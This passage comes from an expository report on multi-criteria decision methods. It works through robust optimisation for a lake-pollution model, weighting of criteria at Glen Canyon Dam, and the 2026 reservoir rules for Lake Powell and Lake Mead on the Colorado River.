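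The searches were probably also incomplete. In one of the additional futures, the schedules from robust optimisation had a hypervolume of 0.454, while those from the multi-scenario version had 0.284, even though it had searched in that future. No set of policies can have a larger hypervolume than the true Pareto front, so the search in that future must have missed good schedules.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally recommend the multi-scenario version as a balance between robustness, performance in single futures and the amount of computation. They would use robust optimisation only for fixed schedules and where robustness clearly matters most. This is sensible for the lake model. But the extra computation for robust optimisation may matter little in a real decision with one irreversible outcome if the model runs quickly, and a council needs a few good policies more than hundreds.

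### How much depends on the chosen futures

The four additional futures came from a procedure by Eker and Kwakkel, which keeps only futures with poor results on every criterion and then picks a set that is as diverse as possible. But the results may be poor because no policy works in that future. In two of the four futures that Bartholomew and Kwakkel used for feedback rules, natural inflow alone pushes the lake past its threshold within 20 years. In those two, a search can only trade benefit against how far and how fast the phosphorus rises. The larger set of policies was still more robust than the original one, but keeping only futures in which the lake can be saved might have improved it further.

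A broad sample of futures can also mislead. For the rule based on a reading of the lake every ten years, robust optimisation found policies that did well on benefit but let the lake cross the pollution threshold more often in the final test than the multi-scenario policies did. Bartholomew and Kwakkel suspect that the 50 futures used in the search made aggressive releases look safer than they were.

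The lake is also an unusually easy case for choosing futures, since all its policies fail under nearly the same conditions. Searching for policies in futures where one policy failed therefore helps with the others too. In infrastructure planning, different strategies may have different weaknesses, and protecting against the failures of one could leave another exposed. The choice of equations can matter even more than the parameters. Hadjimichael, Reed and Quinn (2020), in *Navigating Deeply Uncertain Tradeoffs in Harvested Predator-Prey Systems*, found that classical management assumptions could make the calculated trade-offs for a fishery severely unstable, so they doubt that such trade-offs are a sound basis for people's preferences.

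In the model, the feedback rule uses the exact phosphorus level every year, and the town's farms and factories adjust their releases at once. A real town would have neither advantage. Bartholomew and Kwakkel point out that years can pass between an infrastructure decision and its effect, because construction takes time and budgets are limited. A town that needs five years to build a treatment plant would have to respond well before the lake reached 0.45.

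## Weighting the criteria at Glen Canyon Dam

In the lake example, analysts showed the town its trade-offs and left the choice to the residents. At Glen Canyon Dam, the US government also asked the parties to a long-running dispute how much each criterion should count. The dam stands on the Colorado River in Arizona, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. It produces electricity but traps the sand that used to build beaches downstream. In 2011 the Interior Department announced a new 20-year plan for operating the dam. *Decision Analysis to Support Development of the Glen Canyon Dam … Management Plan* (Runge, LaGory and colleagues, 2015) describes the analysis that the Bureau of Reclamation and the National Park Service used as one of several sources of advice.

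### Nineteen policies

Existing agreements fix how much water the dam releases each year, so all the candidates follow the same rules for the annual total. They differ in how they spread the water over months, days and hours, and in which other measures they allow:

- controlled floods of up to 45,000 cubic feet per second, which lift sand onto the beaches;
- "trout flows", a few days of high water and then a sudden drop that strands young trout;
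- catching and removing trout where the Little Colorado River joins the main river;
- low flows in summer, which warm the water.

Trout matter because they harm young humpback chub, an endangered native fish. Floods restore beaches but also tend to increase the number of trout, which can hurt the chub.

Of the seven alternatives, A continues existing practice. An association of power distributors proposed B, which generates more electricity when demand is high. The two lead agencies developed C, and the seven states of the river basin developed E. F imitates the river's natural pattern, and G keeps the flow steady to conserve sand. After seeing preliminary results for these six, the lead agencies combined features of C and E into D.

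Most of the alternatives include feedback rules, such as triggering a flood when there is enough new sand. Four of them also provide for experiments, after which managers would drop any measure that didn't work. To evaluate these four, the analysts wrote out the simpler policies that managers might settle on after the experiments, which made 19 policies in all. D4, for instance, is a version of D with floods, trout flows and trout removal but without low summer flows.

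### From river flows to 18 scores

Ten modelling teams linked their simulations into a chain. The policy and the inflow to the reservoir determine the hourly releases, which determine how sand moves, how warm the water gets, what grows on the banks and how the fish fare. The analysts took 21 inflow sequences of 20 years each from the records for 1906 to 2010, and combined each with three sediment sequences. They also varied the biological assumptions, using two about whether autumn floods increase trout, two about how well trout flows work and four about how trout and temperature affect young chub. They therefore tested each policy in 21 × 3 × 16 = 1,008 futures.

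Several of the 18 criteria depend on the whole trajectory, and at least two are not sums of yearly rewards. The main criterion for chub is the lowest number of adults at any time in the 20 years. The value of generating capacity depends on the output level that the dam's daily peak exceeds on 90% of August days.

These are the average results of five policies on six of the criteria:

| Policy | Lowest number of adult chub | Electricity ($ million a year) | Sand index | Trout caught per hour | Years with trout removal | Years with trout flows |
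|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (existing practice) | 4,991 | 148.5 | 0.211 | 2.11 | 0.07 | **0** |
| B2 (more hydropower) | 5,541 | **150.4** | 0.222 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| D4 (hybrid) | 5,241 | 146.7 | 0.529 | 2.03 | 1.69 | 3.8 |
| E6 (no floods) | **5,708** | 149.3 | 0.049 | 1.42 | **0** | 2.4 |
| G (steady flow) | 4,741 | 142.9 | **0.576** | **2.81** | 3.05 | 11.0 |

The sand index is the share of transported sand that moves during high flows, when it can settle on beaches. The last two columns exist because several tribes, especially the Hopi and Zuni, had objected to killing trout. Other tribal goals, such as the sacred integrity of the canyons, have no column, either because they weren't expected to differ between the policies or because nobody found a way to measure them.

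No policy dominates another, so all 19 are on the Pareto front. With 18 criteria, this is not very informative. Policy E3 is at least as good as E5 on 17 of them, and E5 stays on the front only because E3 would involve trout removal in an average of 0.47 years out of 20.

### Swing weighting with three criteria

A weighted sum first converts each result $x_i$ to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then adds up the converted scores:

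$$V = \sum_i w_i\,v_i(x_i), \qquad v_i(x_i) = \frac{x_i - \text{worst}_i}{\text{best}_i - \text{worst}_i}.$$

Swing weighting finds the weights $w_i$ by asking about specific improvements. With chub, electricity and sand as the only criteria, it goes as follows.

1. State the range of each criterion. For Glen Canyon, the ranges were 3,000 to 8,500 adult chub, $120 million to $200 million a year, and 0 to 0.6 on the sand index.
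2. Imagine a policy with the worst result on all three, and choose the one criterion to raise from worst to best. Suppose a respondent chooses chub, which gets 100 points.
3. Rate the other two swings against this one. Suppose raising electricity from $120 million to $200 million is worth 60 points to the respondent, and raising the sand index from 0 to 0.6 is worth 40.
4. Divide by the total of 200. The weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

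D4 then scores 0.48, G 0.44, B2 0.42, E6 0.37 and A 0.36.

The weights imply exchange rates. A million dollars a year adds 0.30/80 to the score and one chub adds 0.50/5,500, so this respondent would give up a million dollars a year for about 41 chub. If an analyst replaced the range for electricity with the actual averages of the 19 policies, which run from $141.0 million to $150.4 million, but kept the weight of 0.30, a million dollars would be worth 351 chub and B2 would beat D4 by 0.61 to 0.56. To reflect the respondent's unchanged values, the analyst would have to cut the points for electricity from 60 to about 7, which would put D4 first again. The cut is this large because a swing of $9.4 million is worth proportionally less than one of $80 million.

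A weight of 30% for electricity therefore means nothing without the range it applies to. Ignoring the range was a real risk in this exercise, because the ranges included differences between wet and dry decades. The policies cover only 12% of the range for electricity but 88% of the range for sand. This is harmless if respondents pictured a swing of $80 million a year when they weighted electricity. But a respondent who gave electricity a high weight just because it is important in general would have had much less influence on the result than intended.

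### How agencies and tribes ranked the policies

The Interior Department invited 27 agencies, tribes and organisations to give weights, and 14 did. At a two-day workshop in April 2014 they discussed the criteria, and they then had several weeks to fill in a form. Because 18 criteria are hard to compare at once, the form put them into eight groups. Respondents compared the swings within each group, then compared the groups by imagining that everything in a group went from worst to best. The two lead agencies averaged their weights, so there were 13 sets. Six of them give these scores:

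| Policy | Lead agencies | Fish and Wildlife Service | Salt River Project (utility) | Power distributors | Hopi Tribe | River guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.479 | 0.508 | 0.472 | 0.459 | 0.515 | 0.429 |
| B2 | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.491 | **0.484** | 0.457 | 0.384 |
| D4 | **0.628** | **0.590** | **0.500** | 0.445 | **0.610** | 0.662 |
| E6 | 0.412 | 0.498 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.326 |
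| G | 0.605 | 0.559 | 0.456 | 0.397 | 0.563 | **0.669** |

D4 ranked first under 10 of the 13 sets of weights. B2 ranked first under the weights of the power distributors and of an association of municipal utilities in Utah, and G ranked first under those of the river guides. D4 ranked below existing practice only under the power distributors' weights.

The 13 sets are not a representative sample, so 10 out of 13 can't be treated as a vote. Those who declined included the Pueblo of Zuni and the Western Area Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dam's electricity. Respondents also had preliminary results and a spreadsheet that calculated weights as they typed, so they could have adjusted their weights to favor a policy they liked. They couldn't have done this for D, which the lead agencies designed afterwards.

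Under the lead agencies' weights, D4 has the highest average, and the managers have to choose a policy before they know the weather. Runge and colleagues describe D4 as effectively tied with the next nine policies because each of them beat it in at least some futures. This uses "tied" loosely, since those results show that the best choice in hindsight depends on the weather.

E6 is the best policy for the endangered fish, but with the lead agencies' weights it ranks 16th of 19, below existing practice. It has no floods, so it loses too much sand for the extra chub to offset. Whether sand should outweigh an endangered species is partly a legal question, and the analysts acknowledged that some objectives may take precedence by law. Requiring a minimum number of chub would express that precedence better than giving chub a large weight.

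### What more research could have changed

For years, people involved with the dam had argued that uncertainty about the fish made it impossible to identify the best policy. The value of information tests such a claim. It compares choosing after learning the truth $\theta$ with choosing now:

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_\pi V(\pi,\theta)\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V(\pi,\theta)\big].$$

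EVPI stands for the expected value of perfect information. It is positive only if some answer would change the decision.

If the managers had to choose among the four versions of Alternative C and cared only about the number of chub, they would choose C3, which has no floods and the highest average. C1, which has floods and trout flows, beats C3 by 15 to 55 fish if autumn floods don't increase trout and trout flows work well. The average gain in those cases is 36 fish, and their combined probability is about 24%, based on the probabilities used for the published averages. Knowing in advance whether one of those cases holds would therefore add about 0.24 × 36, or roughly 9 fish, to the expected number of chub. If the managers could choose from all 19 policies, knowing this would add nothing, because E6 has the most chub under all 16 combinations of biological assumptions.

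The result was almost the same for the full scores. In 11 of the 13 weight sets, the same policy scored highest under all 16 combinations. In the other two, knowing the right combination would have raised the score by less than 0.1%. Nobody can know the next 20 years of inflow and sediment, but knowing them would have raised the score more, by 1.5% with the lead agencies' weights.

The biology can be uncertain even when the value is zero. The predicted low point for chub under D4 ranges from about 4,950 to 5,650 depending on the assumptions, but the predictions for the other policies rise and fall with it, so the ranking hardly changes. For these policies and these hypotheses, the disagreement was about values, and more fish research would not have settled it.

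Runge and colleagues point out that temperature might have mattered more if the policies compared had included one with a large effect on it, such as a device on the dam to control water temperature. About 30% of the climate projections for inflow were drier than the driest historical sequence, and the analysts did not simulate them. Instead, they gave extra weight to the driest historical sequences, which left the ranking unchanged.

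In December 2016 the Interior Department adopted Alternative D. The reservoir later fell so low that warm surface water passed through the dam, and smallmouth bass, a non-native predator, began to breed downstream. In July 2024 the department amended the plan to allow releases of colder water from deeper in the reservoir, to keep the bass from spreading. This water bypasses the turbines and generates no electricity. The amendment also revised the rules for when floods can occur. The 2015 analysis had left out measures of how well the river suits warm-water invaders because they hardly differed between the policies. That was reasonable for the policies and inflows it considered, but the bass problem arose under conditions it had not considered.

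### Other ways to find weights

Not every project can hold a workshop, and analysts often use quicker methods. Applied to the five policies and three criteria above, with the workshop's ranges, they give these results:

| Method | Chub | Electricity | Sand | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | D4 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | D4 |
| Rank order | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | D4 |
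| Analytic hierarchy process | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | D4 |
| Spread of the data | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.78 | G |

The effect of equal weights depends on how the analyst divides up the criteria. With equal weights on all 18 criteria at Glen Canyon, D4 scores 0.60 and existing practice 0.56. With equal weights on the eight groups, D4's lead nearly doubles. Three of the 18 criteria depend directly on sand: the sand index, an index of camping area, and an index of how much protective sand the wind can carry over archaeological sites. If the analyst keeps only the camping index of these three, existing practice beats D4 by 0.591 to 0.575.

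The agencies' weights may also have counted some benefits twice. Runge and colleagues recommend counting only things that matter in themselves, not things that matter as a means to something else. But the official goal for sediment is to retain it "for ecological, cultural, and recreational purposes". Someone who gave sand a high weight for the sake of the beaches and also gave camping a high weight counted the beaches twice.

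Rank-order weights require only a ranking of the swings. With three criteria, the weights must satisfy $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3$ and add up to 1. The extreme cases are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the rank-order weights are their average, (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). These weights are a sensible default for a group that can agree on an order but not on numbers. However, they give the top criterion more than five times the weight of the bottom one, even if the group considers the two nearly equal. In the example, D4 beats B2 by only 0.44 to 0.43 with these weights.

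In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, respondents compare criteria in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a respondent says that chub are twice as important as electricity and three times as important as sand, and that electricity is twice as important as sand. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first and last imply that chub are four times as important as sand. The method calculates the weights that best fit the answers and measures the inconsistency, which is useful because people often contradict themselves. Its weakness is that respondents are usually asked how much more important one criterion is than another without being given a range for either.

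Some methods need no judgements and instead give more weight to criteria on which the policies differ more, as measured by the standard deviation or by entropy. Here sand gets 78% of the weight because the policies differ most on sand, even though the imagined respondent cares about it least. Weighting by spread counts these differences twice, because a weighted sum already allows for them: a criterion on which all policies score alike can't affect their order. These methods can't replace a judgement about what matters, though they can show which criteria separate the policies.

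### A new option that reverses an old ranking

Trouble also arises when the range comes from whichever options are on the list. Suppose there are three policies with scores on two criteria, and the analyst rescales each criterion so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, with equal weights. Then someone proposes a fourth policy, S:

| Policy | Scores | Total without S | Total with S |
|---|---|---|---|
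| P | (10, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q | (6, 5) | **0.55** | 0.44 |
| R | (0, 10) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| S | (0, 18) | – | 0.50 |

Q beats P without S, but adding S to the list puts P ahead, even though neither has changed and nobody has changed their mind about them. S widens the range of the second criterion from 10 to 18, so Q's 5 points on it count for 0.28 instead of 0.50. A lobbyist who preferred P to Q could cause the reversal by proposing S.

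The original form of the analytic hierarchy process has the same problem, because it divides each score by the criterion's total over all options. On these numbers, Q first leads P by 0.35 to 0.31, then trails by 0.26 to 0.31. Saaty and his supporters argued that some reversals are legitimate, because a new option can change how rare a quality is. That may be true of fashionable clothes, but it is hard to see why another proposal for operating a dam should change what a beach is worth compared with a megawatt.

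The remedy is to fix the ranges before scoring. If the second criterion always runs from 0 to 10, S scores 1.8 on it and Q stays ahead of P. If it always runs from 0 to 18, P is ahead of Q both before and after S is added. Fixed ranges make the ranking consistent but not necessarily correct, because equal weights imply a different exchange rate between the criteria under each range. Only the people giving the weights can say which rate they mean. At Glen Canyon the ranges were fixed, so the analysts could add Alternative D without asking for new weights or changing the order of the other alternatives.

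### A balanced policy that no weights select

Even with fixed ranges and carefully chosen weights, a weighted sum can fail to select a balanced policy. If three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), one of the first two gets the highest sum under any weights, but ranking each policy by its worse score puts the balanced one first.

A coin toss between the extremes gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), but no single trajectory is balanced. If the utility is the worse of the two scores, the coin toss wins under SER and loses under ESR. The plan for the dam covers one river for 20 years, so people who care about both fish and beaches have little reason to value a balanced average over many hypothetical rivers.

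Ranking policies by their worst score also depends on the choice of ranges, because it compares scores on different criteria directly. With the workshop's ranges for chub, electricity and sand, B2 ranks first, with a lowest score of 0.37. If the ranges come from the five policies in the table instead, D4 ranks first, with a lowest score of 0.51.

### Testing the weights, or doing without exchange rates

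Sensitivity analysis keeps the weighted sum and measures how far the weights can move before a different policy ranks first. In the example with three criteria, the weight on sand would have to fall from 0.20 to about 0.09, with the other two keeping their proportions, before B2 overtook D4. A council divided over whether sand deserves 0.15 or 0.25 doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because D4 ranks first either way. The 13 sets of weights at Glen Canyon served the same purpose for real disagreements. But sensitivity analysis can't find a balanced policy if no set of weights ranks it first.

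Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy and others developed in France from the 1960s, compare policies in pairs. One policy outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough weight and it isn't unacceptably worse on any other. Suppose the weights are again 0.50 for chub, 0.30 for electricity and 0.20 for sand, the required majority is 0.60, and differences of less than 400 chub don't count. Suppose also that a shortfall of more than 0.30 on the sand index or $10 million in electricity is a veto, which prevents a policy from outranking the other. D4 is then as good as B2 on chub and better on sand, which gives it a majority of 0.70. It falls only $3.7 million short in electricity, so it outranks B2. B2 has a larger majority, 0.80 from chub and electricity, but it doesn't outrank D4 because its sand index is 0.307 lower.

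The weights here work like votes, and no amount of electricity can override the veto. However, some pairs of policies remain incomparable, and the comparisons can form a cycle. With equal weights, (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3), which beats (1, 3, 2), which beats (3, 2, 1), each time on two of the three criteria. The thresholds also need justifying, because B2 would outrank D4 as well if the veto threshold for sand were 0.31.

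Instead of maximising, the managers can set a target for each criterion. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often look for an option that is good enough on every count, which he called satisficing. Suppose the managers want at least 5,000 adult chub, $145 million a year and a sand index of 0.45. Five of the 19 policies (C1, D1, D2, D4 and E1) meet all three targets on average. If the chub target rises to 5,200, D1, D4 and E1 remain. Nobody has to decide how many fish a million dollars is worth, and a balanced policy has a good chance of being selected. But targets can be as arbitrary as weights, and as with the standards for the lake, a near miss counts as a failure. When no policy meets every target, the managers have to decide which shortfall matters least, and for that they need exchange rates again.

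A target can also have an upper limit, which suits the trout at Glen Canyon. Anglers want many trout, but for the chub's sake few trout should migrate downstream. The analysis used two criteria, maximising the catch per hour and minimising the number of migrants. Both depend on the size of the trout population, so improving one usually worsens the other. A target range for the catch, such as 2 to 2.5 fish per hour, would express the aim more directly.

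### When adding up is justified

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for an additive score in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). When the results are certain and there are at least three criteria, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that the trade-offs someone accepts among some of the criteria must not depend on the levels of the rest. With only two criteria, a further consistency condition is needed.

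Trout removal is a likely exception. Many of the tribes consider all life sacred but accept that people may take some life, especially to promote other life. Someone with this view might accept several years of trout removal in return for better beaches if the chub were close to collapse, but refuse the same exchange if chub were plentiful. No single weight on trout removal can represent both choices. Runge and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies would have required other methods.

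The analysis assumed linear scales as well as additivity, so an increase from 3,000 to 4,000 adult chub counts as much as one from 7,500 to 8,500. An additive score can instead use curves that rise more steeply where a population is in danger. With linear scales, ESR and SER are equal and the score ignores risk, so a policy that always keeps 5,000 chub scores the same as one that keeps 3,000 or 7,000 with equal probability.

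When the results are uncertain, Keeney and Raiffa require a stronger condition, additive independence. A simple test for two criteria compares two lotteries. One gives an even chance of the best result on both criteria or the worst on both. The other gives an even chance of the best on the first criterion and the worst on the second, or the reverse. Each criterion has the same chances in both lotteries, so an additive score must rate them equally. Someone who wants to be sure of saving either the fish or the beaches prefers the second lottery, so an additive score doesn't represent that person's preferences.

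If preferences over lotteries on one criterion don't depend on the level of the other, and vice versa, a slightly longer formula is enough:

$$U = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + (1-k_1-k_2)\,u_1u_2.$$

With $k_1 = k_2 = 0.7$, the first lottery is worth 0.5 and the second 0.7. With $k_1 = k_2 = 0.3$, the second is worth only 0.3, which suits someone who sees little value in beaches without fish. The product term can therefore express either preference, and unlike the scores that multiply safety terms in automated driving, it doesn't have to reduce the total to zero when one criterion fails. But $k_1$ and $k_2$ no longer have to add up to 1, so respondents must also say how much a single swing is worth compared with both together. With 18 criteria, this would have added questions to an already long form.

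## Thresholds and feasibility on the Colorado River

The analysts at Glen Canyon Dam took as given the yearly release from Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, to Lake Mead downstream. The rules that set this release expired in autumn 2026, as did the rules for cutting deliveries from Lake Mead in a drought. The federal government simulated six replacements under many possible river flows and chose one without stating any weights.

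Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up the river's Upper Basin. Arizona, California and Nevada make up the Lower Basin, which normally receives 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year from Lake Mead. One maf is about 1.23 cubic kilometres. A 1944 treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 maf a year. In August 2026, Lake Mead and Lake Powell together held 12.5 maf, less than a year and a half of these deliveries and the lowest amount since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

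### Six alternatives as rules

In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, published a draft environmental impact statement with five alternatives. It did not name a preferred alternative, to give the seven states time to agree on one. The states did not agree, and in July the agency added a sixth, its preferred alternative, in the *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026).

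| Alternative | Yearly release from Lake Powell depends mainly on | Release (maf) | Largest cut (maf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | nothing; it is normally constant | 8.23 | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | level of Lake Powell | 7.0–9.5 | 1.48 |
| Enhanced Coordination | levels of both lakes, ten-year average flow, Lower Basin deliveries | 4.7–10.8 | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Upper Basin storage, recent flow | 5.0–11.0 | 4.0 |
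| Supply Driven | three-year average flow | 4.7–12.0 | 2.1 |
| Preferred, as modelled | level of Lake Powell | 5.0–12.0 | 3.6 |

The cuts fall on the Lower Basin and include assumed reductions for Mexico. Several alternatives allow larger releases when the lakes are very full.

The alternatives differ in what triggers a response and how large it is. Under Supply Driven, Lake Powell releases 65% of the river's three-year average natural flow, so if the flow stays at 10 maf for three years, the release falls to 6.5 maf. No Action keeps the release at 8.23 maf as long as the dam can physically deliver that much. Under Enhanced Coordination, cuts begin at 1.3 maf when Lakes Powell and Mead are 60% full and rise in a straight line to 3.0 maf at 30%, so the cut is 2.15 maf at 45%. Under No Action, cuts depend on Lake Mead alone and never exceed 0.6 maf.

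From December 2023 to March 2026, the public could also propose rules by designing and simulating strategies in an online tool. The Bureau drew on more than 500 of these strategies when it developed the alternatives.

### The decision of August 2026

The government made its final decision on 21 August 2026, when the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) adopted the preferred alternative for 2027 to 2036. The alternative sets outer limits, such as a maximum cut of 3.0 maf for the three Lower Basin states, and a process for writing the actual rules, normally every two years. It isn't a policy in the usual sense, because it doesn't determine what to do in each situation.

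The Bureau couldn't simulate a set of limits, so it modelled a stand-in policy with definite rules. The Department then declined to adopt the stand-in's specific cuts or how it divides them, so the published scores are for a policy that nobody has adopted.

The first actual rules are in the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), which cover 2027 and 2028. The starting point is the level that Lake Powell is likely to have on 1 October:

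| Projected level of Lake Powell | Releases to try, in order (maf) |
|---|---|
| 3,565 feet or higher | 8.23, 8.0, 7.5 |
| 3,540 to 3,565 feet | 8.0, 7.5, 7.0 |
| below 3,540 feet | 7.0; if that is too much, 6.0 to 7.0, settled in April |

The operators simulate the coming year with each release and choose the first that keeps the lake at 3,510 feet or higher. From October to April they repeat the projection every month and can reduce the release to 6.0 maf. If the lake still seems likely to fall below 3,500 feet, the Department consults the states and tribes about further steps, including a release as low as 5.0 maf. The main projections assume median inflow, so there is about an even chance that actual inflow will be lower. The monthly corrections and the 10-foot margin have to make up for any shortfall. They may be tested early, since SciTechDaily's *Lake Powell Just Hit Its Lowest Level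 Ever* (2026) gives the level on 10 September as 3,517 feet.

The rule for Lake Mead is closer to a fixed schedule. The Lower Basin states lose 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the two years. If projections show the lake below 1,010 feet, the Department consults the states and tribes. The rule doesn't specify what happens after that, so an analyst simulating it has to guess the result of the consultation.

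### Counting months above a mark

The Department calls its method Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty, since nobody can assign agreed probabilities to future flows. Analyses of this kind often report the share of futures in which a reservoir stays above a set level for a set part of the time. With $K$ futures of $T$ months each, and $h_t^{(k)}$ for the level in month $t$ of future $k$, the share for a policy is

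$$\text{share}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\Big\{k : \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : h_t^{(k)} \ge h^*\} \ge q\Big\}.$$

The analyst has to choose the level $h^*$, the required part of the time $q$, and the futures. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentage of months in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet:

| Average flow over ten years (maf) | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
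| Constant release | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% | 10% |
| Flexible release | 100% | 92% | 88% | 85% | 70% |

With a standard of 90% of months, the constant release succeeds in three of five futures and the flexible release in two. Lowering the standard to 80% raises the flexible release to four futures and leaves the constant release at three.

A vulnerability analysis looks for the simplest description of what the futures in which a policy fails have in common. Under the 80% standard, the constant release starts to fail when average flow drops to somewhere between 11 and 10 maf, and the flexible release when it drops to somewhere between 10 and 9 maf. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf, so both policies would have met the standard in the past, but the constant release has less room for a drier future. The flow threshold is often more useful to a manager than the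 share of futures in which a policy fails, because it doesn't depend on how many dry futures the analyst included and it gives the manager a quantity to watch.

The final statement similarly uses four groups of futures, defined by average flow from 2027 to 2036: 12 to 13 maf, 11 to 12, 10 to 11, and below 10. In the wettest group, No Action differs noticeably from the other alternatives. As the groups get drier, the other alternatives also diverge from one another, and protecting the lakes requires increasingly large cuts.

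### Two lakes, two rankings

In the driest group, which the Bureau calls critically dry, the three most protective alternatives have these results:

| Alternative | Months with Lake Powell above 3,500 feet | Months with Lake Mead above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | **87%** | 44% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 72% | 41% |
| Preferred, as modelled | 62% | **51%** |

Supply Driven keeps Lake Powell above its threshold in 35% of months, and Basic Coordination does so in 20%. Of the three alternatives in the table, the preferred alternative ranks last at Lake Powell and first at Lake Mead, probably partly because water held in one lake can't also be in the other.

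How often each lake must be above its mark matters just as much. If the standard is more than half of all months at each lake, only the preferred alternative passes. If it is 70% at Lake Powell and 40% at Lake Mead, the other two pass and the preferred alternative fails. The Bureau of Reclamation concludes that the preferred limits can protect critical infrastructure in the majority of these conditions, but at Lake Mead that majority is one percentage point.

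The levels are also open to question. Lake Mead's critical level is 950 feet, and the comparison adds a margin of 25 feet. The decision uses a margin of 50 feet because the Bureau has to deliver water orders it has already approved and so can't reduce releases quickly. The rules for 2027 and 2028 use a margin of 60 feet. Suppose one policy holds Lake Mead constantly at 985 feet, and another leaves it at 1,020 feet half the time and 960 feet the other half. The first policy scores 100% with a mark of 975 feet but zero with a mark of 1,000 feet, while the second scores 50% with either. The Bureau's ranking at 975 feet therefore may not hold at the level where its managers intend to act.

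### Who takes the cuts

The Bureau modelled two ways to divide a cut of 1.5 maf. One follows a proposal by the three Lower Basin states. The other follows legal priority, under which much of Arizona's supply ranks below California's. For comparison, this report adds a third division, in proportion to normal deliveries. The figures are in thousands of acre-feet, with the percentage of each party's normal supply in brackets.

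| | States' proposal | Legal priority | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760 (27%) | 1,161 (41%) | 467 (17%) |
| California | 440 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 733 (17%) |
| Nevada | 50 (17%) | 89 (30%) | 50 (17%) |
| Mexico | 250 (17%) | 250 (17%) | 250 (17%) |

Under the states' proposal, Nevada and Mexico lose exactly their proportional share, and Arizona and California divide the rest in a way that falls between priority and proportional sharing. The largest modelled cut, 3.6 million acre-feet distributed by priority, would take 67% of Arizona's normal supply, 71% of Nevada's, 40% of Mexico's and 21% of California's.

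The rules for 2027 and 2028 adopt the states' figures for Arizona, California and Nevada if the three sign an agreement. Otherwise, the Secretary of the Interior divides the cut under existing law. Mexico's reductions are decided separately under the treaty. The simulations gave Mexico one sixth of every cut under all alternatives, so they can't show whether a different share would be fairer.

The basin's 30 tribes have their own water rights, and some depend on supplies that priority cuts would reduce early. The Department has created a federal pool of up to 450,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead for them. The pool must first meet federal obligations under water-rights settlements, and the rest can replace up to a quarter of the water that certain Arizona tribes lose. But the pool can't deliver any water in a year that begins with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, which is when tribes are likely to need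 it most.

The Upper Basin has no compulsory cuts under the framework, only voluntary contributions of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year. Its main contribution so far has been water from reservoirs above Lake Powell. In one earlier operation, the planned release from these reservoirs was 500,000 acre-feet, while the Lower Basin received 480,000 acre-feet less from Lake Powell. In 2026 the planned release was 660,000 to 1 million acre-feet, and the Lower Basin's reduction was 1.48 million. The new rules let any state request a consultation if it considers this balance unfair, but they don't define a fair balance.

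### Powers, dams and money

Existing law allows the Secretary to reduce deliveries from Lake Mead. The Bureau designed Basic Coordination to work without new agreements between water users, and No Action would largely return to the practice before 2007. Parts of the other alternatives may need new agreements or new legal authority. Enhanced Coordination, for example, shares cuts proportionally, while the adopted framework permits departures from legal priority only if the water-rights holders consent. Parts of the 2019 drought plan required an act of Congress.

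The dams also limit releases and power generation when the reservoirs are low. Once Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, water can no longer reach the turbines and has to leave through bypass tubes. These have less than half the capacity of the turbine pipes, according to Grist's *As the Colorado River shrinks, calls to drain Lake Powell grow*. The Department of the Interior doubts they can reliably carry the whole release for long. At Lake Mead, power generation stops below 950 feet and releases become restricted. At 895 feet, known as dead pool, almost no water can pass through the dam.

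A policy can therefore order a release that the dam can't make. In the Bureau's model, which accounts for this limit, No Action orders the smallest cuts but often leads to large forced cuts in dry futures, as Lake Mead approaches dead pool. An analyst who counted only the ordered cuts would rank No Action first for water users.

Funding limits what voluntary programmes can achieve. The plan for the Lower Basin includes another 700,000 acre-feet of conservation between 2026 and 2028 through voluntary agreements, which have often depended on federal payments. According to a report described in KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026), federal spending on five conservation programmes fell from $675 million to $200 million between two successive 18-month periods. The government also cancelled existing contracts with farmers, which may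 make others reluctant to sign new ones.

Upstream reserves are limited too. Utah's river commissioner, Gene Shawcroft, says Flaming Gorge reservoir might provide another half a million acre-feet after the million ordered in 2026, but not much more (FOX 13 News, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?*, 2026). A policy that relies on such releases may work for one or two dry years and fail in the third.

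### Filter or matter of degree

Feasibility can be a filter that removes candidates before anyone scores them, or a criterion on which some candidates score better than others. The Bureau used it both ways. It ran preliminary simulations of proposals from the Upper and Lower Basin states, concluded that neither group's proposals were a suitable basis for operating the two lakes together, and did not carry them forward as separate alternatives. But it kept alternatives that depend on agreements nobody has signed.

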